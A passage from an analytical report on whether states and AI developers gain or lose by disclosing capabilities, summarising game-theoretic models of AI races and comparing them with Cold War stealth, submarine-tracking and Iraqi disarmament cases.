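where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving a technology they already understand.

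The paper compares three settings:

- **Unknown capabilities.** Neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same level of safety.
- **Private capabilities.** Each state knows its own capability, and stronger states are more careful because they are likely to win anyway.
- **Public capabilities.** Both states know both capabilities, and their safety depends on the gap.

The unknown setting is never riskier than the private one. The public setting is less risky than the private one unless decisiveness is high. In the paper's main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the public setting becomes the riskier of the two when decisiveness rises above 6.

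Learning the size of the gap between them makes states more careful if the gap is large and less careful if it is small. When the gap is large, the laggard sees that cutting corners on safety would probably not be enough to win, and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. When it is small, each state sees that a slight cut in safety could win the race.

Decisiveness (m) determines how dangerous a near tie is. If two states have equal capabilities and know it, a small cut in safety of size c raises a state's chance of winning by mc/4. The state stops cutting when this benefit no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster, at a safety level of 2/(m × enmity). With enmity at 0.9, the risk of disaster in an exact tie is zero when m is 2, 56 percent when m is 5 and 89 percent when m is 20. States that don't know they are tied respond less sharply to decisiveness, so secrecy protects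 them when m is high but helps little when it is low.

Luck also makes wide gaps less safe, because a reckless laggard sometimes wins. With a gap of 0.8 and m at 5, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.91 and the laggard 0.35. The laggard wins 23 percent of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is 22 percent. If the leader were certain to win, the risk would be 11 percent.

The finding about high decisiveness depends on how much states differ in capability. The formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* describe the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, they give a risk of 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public. Openness is clearly worse here only when capabilities vary more, as in the earlier example with µ at 2.

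Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which carelessness by the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The risk then rises in all three settings, because each state ignores part of the harm from its own corner-cutting. This version seems closer to the AI race, since American and Chinese companies both release models long before anyone wins.

### Do past races fit?

The paper illustrates its results with four historical cases:

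| | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private capabilities | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | US-Soviet missile race: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Washington might not have raced to build missiles if Moscow had really been ahead and had proved it.

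In the space race, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its ability by launching the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, gave its delayed satellite programme a higher priority and launched in January 1958. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil could have built them too, but knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were and chose not to.

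These cases are weak evidence for the model, because they mostly show countries changing how fast they built, not how many precautions they took. The cases also have other possible explanations. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had reason to fear international retaliation.

The atomic bomb is a better test, because some scientists involved worried about a disaster that would affect everyone. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American government thought a bomb was achievable. It spent heavily and went on to test the bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable. The change fits the prediction that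 risk-taking increases with decisiveness.

But the paper also cites the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In the model, a leader that knows its rival is far behind should become more careful.

### Races that go on for years

In the models so far, each state chooses its safety level once, but real governments can watch their rivals and respond. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, starts with a one-off choice and then extends it over time. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses normal or accelerated development, and acceleration by either one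 brings a risk of harm to both.

Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40, and that a country that develops normally has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Suppose acceleration by one or both countries also lowers each country's payoff by 10 because of the expected harm. If both develop normally, each has an even chance of winning and expects 70. If only one accelerates, it expects 78 and the other expects 42. If both accelerate, each expects 60. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the power-grid example.

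If the expected harm is 25 instead of 10, a country that accelerates alone expects a payoff of only 63, so it has no reason to abandon normal development while its rival sticks to it. But if the rival accelerates, the country still does better by accelerating too (45 against 27). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, so each country needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

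In general, restraint can be stable only if the expected harm is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the values of coming first and second, and x is the careful country's chance of winning. In this model, governments therefore have a reason to share evidence that AI is dangerous, as distinct from evidence of their own strength. If Washington convinced Beijing that the expected harm was 25 rather than 10, Beijing would want to act differently.

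In the multi-round version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn smaller benefits from their AI. With the expected harm back at 10, countries that commit to one pace can sustain restraint only if normal development earns them sufficiently more per round than accelerating alone. The difference must be about 0.9 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 8 if the chance is 50 percent. Even an honest demonstration would therefore make restraint harder if it convinced a rival that AGI was close.

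Abraham and colleagues also let countries respond to each other's past choices. Two countries might agree to develop AI at a normal pace, and to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. The threat works only if they can detect cheating, so verification matters more in long races.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is bleaker. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is that each sabotages the other. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that come with AGI makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

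Repetition can support restraint in one of the two RAND papers but adds to instability in the other, probably because countries in Root's model can damage each other during the race. If so, telling a rival about a capability has another disadvantage, because it may show the rival what to sabotage.

### Hidden models and early warning

AI companies usually have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how these unreleased models affect a race between two companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

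In one model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety knowledge improves. If the risk is low, they race anyway. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can happen.

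Suppose a company's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a fixed lag, when the company deploys a model. A company that has promised to pace can secretly race during the lag and have a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting.

The companies can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. In one of the paper's examples, safety improves half as fast as a racing company's AI. If we keep those values and assume that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the companies can keep pacing with a lag of up to about 0.6 periods when the disaster rate is 0.9 per period, but only about 0.2 periods when it is 0.7. If the rate is below 0.5, they can't sustain pacing however short the lag is.

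In the middle range, a company can benefit by committing to reveal its internal progress early, for instance by letting an outside evaluator track it. For governments, this implies that publishing test results for released models isn't enough, because rivals also need to know about unreleased ones.

### Proving restraint as well as strength

The country that is ahead may also frighten its rival into attacking, as the commitment problem suggests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could persuade a rival that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival. Patell and Guest consider the case where AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely, though they doubt this is technically possible.

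In one model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and then the rival decides whether to start a war before the United States gains its advantage. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States decides whether to dominate it. For example, war could reduce each side's payoff by 30. Domination could reduce the rival's payoff by 200 and add 100 to the United States' payoff if it is aggressive, or nothing if it is restrained.

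The United States could try to signal restraint by spending money it cannot recover. A restrained United States would pay up to 30 to prevent the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100 from domination. The rival learns nothing from the spending, because an aggressive government would also pay any amount that a restrained one would.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government would keep the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a government's reputation would be enough, partly because American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. They suggest the United States could place something valuable under another country's control, such as a large number of AI chips that American companies would use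 remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. However, a government with overwhelming power might take them back.

A change of leadership can also undermine a promise. With these numbers, the rival holds back only if it thinks a restrained government has at most a 15 percent chance of turning aggressive (30 divided by 200).

Patell and Guest note that restraint is easier to demonstrate when the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. If the rival puts the chance of such an advantage at one in three, it will tolerate a 45 percent chance that the US government turns aggressive. A demonstration of American AI strength could remove this uncertainty, and Washington would then have to do much more to reassure its rival.

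### Why developers that are behind release their models

A developer can also disclose a great deal by releasing its model openly. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models this choice for developers that may be companies or countries. Each wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. Opening a model helps its developer, because outsiders fix bugs and suggest improvements and the publicity attracts staff. It also helps rivals, who can study the model and build on it. Opening is worthwhile if the developer gains more than its best rival does.

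Suppose three developers are at 100, 90 and 60, and opening a model adds 8 to its developer's position. If the developer at 60 opens its model and the leader gains 2 from it, the gap falls from 40 to 34. If the leader opens its model and the developer at 90 gains 15 from it, the lead falls from 10 to 3. So the developer that is far behind opens its model and the leader doesn't.

In this model, openness suggests that a developer is behind, even though anyone can measure an open AI's strength, whereas in the unravelling argument silence makes a state look weak. The results don't strictly conflict, because the developer wants to improve its AI and the state wants to impress its rival. An official who sees an open release should consider both motives.

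The payoffs include only scientific progress, not revenue, misuse or military advantage. The model can help explain why a company would want to open its AI models, but it can't show whether the company's government should allow this.

### What the models imply for disclosure

| Model | Disclosure helps when | Disclosure does harm or little good when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | the gap is wide, or enmity and capability are low | rivals are nearly tied and enmity is high |
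| Emery-Xu and colleagues | a small lead matters little | a small lead matters a lot and rivals are close |
| Abraham and colleagues | it shows that AI is dangerous or that a country is holding back | it makes AGI look close |
| Root | it shows dangers that both countries share | it helps the rival plan sabotage |
| Fudenberg and Koh | it reveals unreleased models early | the risk is too low for anyone to slow down |
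| Patell and Guest | it shows that the leader can't easily abuse its power | it shows strength alone |
| Mladenovic and colleagues | the developer is behind | the developer is ahead |

The models differ most on the effect of transparency between close rivals. In the first two it can lead to disaster, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it helps prevent one. The difference depends largely on whether rivals can respond to each other. If each side chooses its safety level once, learning that a rival is close only increases the temptation to cut corners. If each side can respond, learning about the rival's progress also exposes cheating, so there is less to gain from it.

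So a government should distinguish between disclosing how strong it is and disclosing how it is behaving. Evidence that it is holding back is useful in most of the models that run over time, whereas evidence of its strength can easily do harm. But it's difficult to provide one without the other, because an inspector who checks that a laboratory isn't secretly racing will probably find out how good its best AI model is.

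It's also hard to tell which part of the table applies to the United States and China. CAISI's estimate that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind could describe a wide gap or a near tie, depending on how much eight months matters. None of the models includes a way to convert months into units of capability, and nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. People who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly have reason to think decisiveness is high, while those who expect the benefits to come from slow adoption across the economy have reason to think it is low.

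### What changes when the assumptions do

Most of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker, but in the United States private companies choose how carefully to develop AI, and they compete with each other as well as with China. If two American companies are nearly tied, proof that China is far behind won't do much to make them more careful. The benefit of revealing a wide gap therefore depends on a government that can control the pace of its own companies, while news of a near tie can make companies less careful without any government direction.

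*Racing to the Precipice* and the model that adds luck also fix in advance who knows what. If states could choose, they might not choose openness. In the earlier example with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, a state with a capability of 1.5 expects a payoff of 0.56 if both sides keep their capabilities private and 0.50 if both publish them. The strongest possible state expects 1 if both keep them private and 0.75 if both publish. States with a capability of 1 or less expect the same either way, so no state gains from an agreement to publish. Unravelling doesn't start in this example because a rival that learns it is behind drops its precautions instead of making concessions.

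When states have unequal information, the risk also depends on who learns what. In the near tie between states at 1.5 and 1.4, the risk was 25 percent with private capabilities and 90 percent with public ones. Suppose the leader learns its rival's capability through spying and the rival doesn't suspect it. The rival still chooses a safety level of 0.7, which gives it a score of 0.7. The leader can then win with a safety level just below 0.8, which puts the disaster risk at about 20 percent. So the danger in a near tie comes mainly from both sides knowing about it. Secret intelligence can make the government that holds it safer, though this advantage may disappear once the rival suspects the spying.

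If states can lie, public knowledge of capabilities requires some way to check them. Otherwise each side has reason to ignore what the other claims, as in Fearon's crisis model. Each state then knows only its own strength, which is better than public knowledge if they are nearly tied in a decisive race and worse if they are far apart. A false claim may also be partly believed. Khrushchev's boasts helped convince American officials that they were behind, but the officials didn't give up.

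Lying would also weaken the case for early warning, because a company that can hide its best model from an evaluator in effect restores the lag. It would weaken the threat to accelerate if a rival cheats too, because that threat deters only cheating the other side can detect.

The signalling results hold up best, since Patell and Guest already assume that an aggressive government will pretend to be restrained. Their conclusion that a government proves nothing by wasting money doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but it does depend on how large and lasting an advantage AI gives its owner. If that advantage were modest and temporary, an aggressive government would gain less by pretending, and a smaller penalty would keep it to its promise.

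## Stealth aircraft and submarine tracking in the Cold War

In the late 1970s the United States secretly had a design for aircraft that Soviet radar could barely detect, and its navy could secretly follow Soviet missile submarines, sometimes for a whole patrol. Washington announced the stealth aircraft in 1980 but only hinted at the submarine tracking until 1986. Green and Long's two conditions for revealing a secret are that the owner could replace it or that the rival would struggle to counter it. They tested these conditions mainly on submarines, so stealth is a useful second check.

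### What was secret about stealth

Stealth research was public at first. In 1974 a Pentagon advisory panel studied how NATO aircraft would fare against Warsaw Pact air defences, because ground defences had inflicted heavy losses on attacking aircraft in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then paid for studies of an aircraft that radar would not detect, and in June 1975 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported the project and named three of the companies involved. According to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020), a study from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the Soviets learned about stealth from the American press within a year of the first studies.

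The Pentagon then classified the work. Lockheed built two test aircraft under the code name HAVE BLUE, and radars, including Soviet ones, hardly detected them in flight tests. In November 1978 the Air Force started a programme to turn the design into an attack aircraft, the F-117. By 1980 Moscow knew that the Americans were working on stealth, but the United States was still keeping secret that the technology worked, how it worked, and that an aircraft was on its way.

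### The announcement of August 1980

In 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1, a bomber designed to get under Soviet radar by flying very low. The B-1 was expensive, a new cruise missile could do some of its work, and stealth looked more promising. But Carter could not mention stealth in public, and his critics accused him of neglecting the bomber force.

On August 22, 1980, during Carter's campaign against Ronald Reagan, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a new stealth technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The programme's managers were shocked, and Reagan's side accused the administration of playing politics with a military secret.

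The charge was at least partly right. Mahnken writes that the administration made the announcement in part to deflect criticism over the B-1. He also gives a less partisan reason, that the F-117 was about two years from deployment and would soon need budgets too large to hide. The budgets explain why the secret could not last much longer, but the campaign probably determined the date. The administration could have waited until after the vote, as Reagan's did in 1988 when it held back the F-117's unveiling until just after the election.

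Brown's announcement was self-interested, but it's hard to call it an institutional failure, because the damage that officials could have foreseen was small. He confirmed something Aviation Week had reported five years earlier and revealed nothing about the design. Moscow also had reason to discount a boast from a defense secretary whose president was fighting for re-election. Carter could instead have briefed his critics in Congress secretly and put up with the public attacks, but that would have protected the secret only slightly better, and for a short time.

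American intelligence gave them some basis for that confidence. From 1977 to 1985 Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States and could report how well Soviet radar might cope with stealth aircraft. In 1985, a US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to these aircraft for at least another decade. It cited the limits of Soviet sensors and computers, the huge cost of replacing the existing defences, and the slow pace of Soviet weapons development. A 1988 CIA assessment quoted by Green and Long found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

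### Hiding the aircraft until 1988

After 1980 the Pentagon admitted that it was pursuing stealth but not that it had a working aircraft. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and became operational in October 1983 at a new $200 million base in the Nevada desert. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it to bomb Libya, but Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, was reluctant to reveal it.

The Air Force was even stricter about secrecy with the B-2, a larger stealth bomber. It ranked the programme's priorities as security, performance, schedule and cost. Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the price. Even so, the FBI discovered in 1981 that an engineer had sold the Soviets information about the bomber's radar, and three years later it arrested another for trying to sell B-2 secrets. Members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon was using classification to avoid scrutiny, so in June 1986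 the Air Force published a fact sheet with the programme's total cost.

The Pentagon unveiled the F-117 on November 10, 1988, and displayed the B-2 twelve days later. By then newspapers had printed many guesses about stealth aircraft, and a toy company was selling a model of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that looked little like the real thing. Some of the confusion was probably deliberate. According to Green and Long, the United States allegedly chose its false details using the "Farewell Dossier", which French intelligence had obtained and which showed most of what Soviet spies were trying to learn about Western technology.

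The worst leak of stealth technology came from using the aircraft in combat. In 1999, a Serbian missile shot down an F-117 during NATO's air war over Kosovo. Serbia reportedly gave pieces of the wreck to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve air defences against stealth.

### Revealing weapons to make Moscow spend

Mahnken focuses mainly on disclosure as a way to make a rival waste money. The Soviet Union was an obvious target because it spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons between 1945 and the early 1960s, and air defence still took about 15 percent of its military budget in later years. American strategists expected each new type of bomber to draw more Soviet money into defending territory and away from weapons that threatened the United States.

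| Programme | How Washington revealed it | Intended effect | Documented effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-1 bomber | In public from the start | More spending on defences against low-flying aircraft | The B-1 influenced the design of a Soviet bomber, the Tu-160 |
| F-117 and B-2 | Technology announced in 1980, aircraft shown in 1988 | Existing air defences become obsolete and costly to replace | Soviet air defence budget grew 8 percent a year after the F-117 entered service |
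| Homing Overlay missile tests | A rigged success in 1984 | Spending on missile defence | Soviet leaders feared American missile defence, but nobody has tied this to the test |

A budget growing 8 percent a year increases by almost half in five years. But Washington was still hiding the F-117 when the increase began, and it was also reviving the B-1, of which Reagan ordered 100. The Soviets had several reasons to spend more, so it's impossible to tell how much of the money was a response to stealth. In an article for War on the Rocks, Mahnken counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 as a success against the Soviet Union. The spending figures are better evidence for the effect of American bombers in general than for the effect of unveiling the two stealth aircraft in 1988, three years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

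Weinberger claimed in his annual report to Congress in 1987 that America's ability to get through Soviet airspace had already cost Moscow the equivalent of more than $120 billion. That figure covers strategic air defence as a whole, and he was asking Congress for money at the time.

The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, both very expensive, in response to American projects for fast, high-flying aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft and had its bombers fly low instead, where the new Soviet weapons were a poor match for them. This was the clearest example of Soviet waste, though Mahnken doesn't present it as something the United States planned.

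The Homing Overlay Experiment included a deception. In each of four tests between February 1983 and June 1984, the US Army fired an interceptor at an incoming missile. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, the directors dropped the self-destruct plan but illuminated the target, which made it easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find. Officials announced that the interceptor had destroyed the target.

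The deception began as a way to spoil Soviet intelligence on American missile defence, and only later became an attempt to make the Soviets spend money. The Pentagon abandoned it because the early misses made it hard to present a system as reliable, and because the deception was difficult to manage and took up staff. Another reason was that if Moscow discovered the trick, it would start to doubt American technology in general, which would also have weakened honest demonstrations. Mahnken cites a 1993 New York Times report that the rigged test fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin.

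Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders treated Reagan's statement about missile defence as a real threat. But he was describing their reaction to the statement, so his account doesn't show that the test persuaded anybody.

### How the Navy followed Soviet submarines

Soviet submarines were noisy. Their machinery and propellers gave off steady, low-pitched tones that carry a long way through deep water. Cote (2000), in *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, describes how the US Navy used those tones to find them:

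1. The Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed, picked up the sound. The original arrays had 40 microphones along 1,000 feet of cable.
2. Computers on shore split the sound into narrow bands of frequency, in which a steady tone stands out from the noise of the sea. American submarines also built up a library of recordings, because each Soviet submarine had its own mix of sounds.
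3. Patrol aircraft flew to the area and dropped floating microphones that showed which direction the sound came from. Several directions together gave a position.
4. An American attack submarine moved in behind the target, where the target's own sonar was deaf, and followed it. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again.

Until the 1970s, Soviet missile submarines had to cross lines of American and allied listening posts to get within range of the United States. Both sides seem to have assumed that any missile submarine still at home when war began would never reach its firing position.

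The Navy tried to hide how well it could track Soviet submarines. When its forces followed up a SOSUS contact, they only listened, because sonar pulses would have alerted the Soviet crew. They often trained on diesel trawlers, which sound much like a submarine running its diesel engines. The secrecy also hampered the Navy's own forces, because the intelligence officers who controlled SOSUS were slow to share its data with the ships and aircraft that needed it. Sharing improved substantially only in the 1980s, when operating commanders gained more control over the system.

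The Americans were this cautious because the Soviets could respond by building quieter submarines. When asked whether the Soviets could copy American quietening methods, which mostly took careful engineering, one official agreed that there was "no real magic in the technology".

Yet the Soviets were very slow to respond. American specialists predicted quiet Soviet submarines from the early 1960s, and in 1976 they were embarrassed again when the new Delta class turned out to be loud. One possible explanation is that the powerful ministries that owned the Soviet shipyards didn't want the expense, which would mean the U.S. Navy had exaggerated the risk of disclosure. But the Soviets may have been slow because they didn't know how easily the Americans could hear them, in which case the secrecy was working. The evidence does not settle which explanation matters more.

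### Hints to Moscow

While the Navy hid its methods, American officials kept suggesting that it would sink Soviet missile submarines in a war. Perse (1986) collected their statements in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, written for the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the Navy. In 1976, an admiral told Congress that in combat the Navy could not tell missile submarines from attack submarines. In 1977, another said that all enemy submarines would be "fair game". In 1979, the head of the Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, said the Soviets should understand that there would be "no sanctuaries" for their forces.

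The Carter administration sometimes contradicted them. Its arms control report for the 1980 fiscal year stated that US policy was not to develop the ability to attack Soviet missile submarines. The next year's report renounced only a disarming first strike, and by the 1983 edition, under Reagan, the denials had disappeared. Perse thinks the denials would not have reassured Soviet readers anyway, given everything else officials were saying.

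The Navy also used demonstrations. At least three times in the 1980s, it sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to show Moscow how fast it could reach Soviet waters. When Hayward's successor, Admiral James Watkins, visited a submarine under the Arctic ice in 1985, the Navy made sure the press heard about it. In January 1986, Watkins wrote that the Navy would wage "an aggressive campaign against all Soviet submarines, including ballistic missile submarines". He argued that sinking them during a conventional war would shift the nuclear balance and make Moscow less inclined to escalate.

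None of this revealed to the Soviets where the SOSUS arrays were or how often American submarines had followed theirs. As with stealth, Washington publicized the result but kept the method secret.

### The spy ring and the Soviet response

The secret was less safe than the Navy believed. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* reports that John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold code material to the Soviets from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. The FBI arrested him and three accomplices in May 1985. Watkins said at the time that the greatest potential damage was to anti-submarine warfare, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, said coded messages could show how the Navy detected Soviet vessels and how well its methods worked.

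The Soviets responded in two main ways. From 1973 their navy deployed Delta submarines, whose missiles could fly 3,500 to 4,500 miles. They could reach American targets from waters near home without crossing the SOSUS lines, and the rest of the fleet could protect them there in so-called bastions. The Soviets also made their submarines quieter. The Victor III, first deployed in 1978, surprised the US Navy, and the Akula of the mid-1980s was about as quiet as many American submarines and could elude SOSUS.

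Green and Long say the United States lost much of its advantage because of the Walker spy ring and took years to recover some of it. The dates are consistent with this, since Walker was selling secrets before the Deltas and the quieter submarines appeared. But missile ranges were growing anyway, and Holmes points out that longer-range missiles let the Soviets follow an old preference for defence. Without records of the Soviet decisions, nobody can say how much Walker's information sped up these changes.

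Accounts also differ on how the Navy came to understand the bastions. Cote writes that it did so in 1981, when it first broke the Walker ring, four years before the arrests. CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight* instead credits secret intercepts of Soviet plans. CNA's own analysts had already worked out the bastion strategy, but one admiral mocked them, and the Navy still expected Soviet submarines to attack shipping.

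The Navy's threats were meant to keep the best Soviet attack submarines at home guarding the missile submarines, so they couldn't attack ships carrying troops and supplies to Europe. Soviet exercises shifted in that direction, but the change began in the mid to late 1970s, before the boldest American statements and the mass sailings. Those signals can't have started the shift, but they may have encouraged the Soviets to continue it.

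Whether the threats helped prevent a war is even less certain. One interviewee in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, a collection from a naval affairs forum, knew of no study of Soviet archives that could answer the question. He had worried at the time that the strategy would make a war more likely to escalate.

### Who wanted to reveal and who wanted to conceal

Mahnken describes how different parts of the Pentagon have different reasons to reveal or conceal weapons. Offices that buy weapons like to publicise their progress because it protects their funding, while security offices exist to keep secrets. Commanders want surprise in wartime but also need to train with the equipment. He thinks only officials at the level of the defense secretary or the heads of the services can weigh these competing interests.

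In 1980 the defense secretary, with an election to consider, overrode the stealth program's managers and disclosed its existence. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, later complained that "there's no deterrence in a black [secret] program." Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, however, was reluctant to use stealth aircraft against Libya because doing so could expose them. The Air Force kept details of the B-2 secret to protect it from Soviet countermeasures and, according to critics in Congress, to avoid questions about its cost.

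The Navy intelligence officers who ran SOSUS benefited from secrecy, but the admirals in Washington benefited from speaking publicly, because hunting submarines in the Arctic justified a force of 100 attack submarines and an expensive new class, the Seawolf. Perse took many of his quotations from congressional hearings on the defence budget, where the speakers were often addressing Congress first and Moscow second. Their statements still mattered as signals to Moscow because they helped to fund the submarines, which were much more convincing than a speech.

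### How well the theory predicts these choices

| Secret | Could the US replace it? | Could Moscow counter it soon? | Theory suggests | Washington's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That stealth worked | Partly, with cruise missiles and low-flying bombers | Unlikely | Reveal | Announced in 1980 |
| How stealth worked | No | More easily than without the details | Conceal | Concealed, with false leads |
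| Submarine tracking in the 1960s and 1970s | No | Yes, with quieter submarines | Conceal | Methods concealed, some hints |
| Threat to submarines in Soviet home waters in the 1980s | Partly | It was already doing so | Unclear | Hinted, then declared in 1986 |

The theory does well on the first three, though the middle columns are easier to fill in when one already knows the answer. It is weakest on timing. Washington's reasons for announcing stealth in 1980 were largely domestic, and the two conditions hardly changed from then until 1988, yet the government hid the F-117 throughout that period. Weinberger's caution explains part of the delay, and the election calendar explains the last few weeks or months.

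In the 1980s submarine case, the Soviets were able to respond, which should favour secrecy. But they had already moved their missile submarines and begun to quieten them, so a public threat gave them little new reason to act. This suggests a small correction to the second condition, which is that a government should consider only how much more its rival will do because of the disclosure. Perse similarly thought that Watkins's 1986 article could hardly have surprised the Soviets.

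Mahnken's other considerations include how much the rival cares about the capability and how quickly the owner can produce the next one. The speed of replacement may help explain the 1988 disclosure of stealth aircraft. The B-2 was eight months from its first flight, and the Air Force would have struggled to hide a large bomber once it was flying regularly.

### What a few American cases cannot show

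Historians can study only the secrets that have come out. Northrop's TACIT BLUE, another stealth aircraft, flew 135 times between 1982 and 1985, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1996. Other programmes may still be secret. If so, they are missing from any test of the theory, and the known cases make disclosure look more common than it is.

All of these decisions also came from one government facing one rival, and much of the evidence about that rival comes from American intelligence. A study of Soviet choices might give different results, since Soviet leaders didn't have to defend a cancelled bomber to voters or justify submarines to Congress.

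The United States had also spent decades learning how the Soviet system worked, and spies such as Tolkachev reported on Soviet radar. Mahnken thinks Washington knows much less about China today. He also doubts that provoking a rival into spending would work as well now. The Soviet economy was a fraction of the size of America's, so Washington could outspend Moscow in an exchange and still come out ahead. Against China, he argues, it would need to choose contests in which China's response costs more than the American move.

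## Iraq, 1991–2003: a government that could not prove it had disarmed

After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to prove that it no longer had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, together known as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). This was harder than proving that a weapon exists, which the United States could do for its stealth aircraft by showing them in public. Iraq got rid of nearly all its WMD within about a year, but the United States invaded in March 2003 on the grounds that Iraq still had them. Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, taped many of his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings, so historians can follow the Iraqi side unusually closely.

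### The weapons and the ceasefire terms

Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. By January 1991 it had also put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads and was within a few years of building a nuclear weapon. These findings come from the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), known as the Duelfer report after Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the 2003 invasion. According to its chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam valued these weapons because he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's offensives and that the threat of using WMD had kept American forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991.

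In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had inspected Iraqi reactors for years without noticing the bomb programme, would check the nuclear work. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the rest. In the meantime, the economic sanctions imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait would remain. They did serious harm because Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals.

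Compliance would not lift the sanctions automatically. The Security Council would have to agree, and the United States and Britain could each veto.

### Declaring only what others knew

Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the arms industry, oversaw Iraq's first declaration. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer described the discussions in a talk at Oxford, *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023). The weapons scientists advised Kamel to declare everything, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Kamel decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew.

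Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, flew to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis a way out by suggesting they might have misread the resolution. They insisted there was no nuclear programme, then admitted to one within days.

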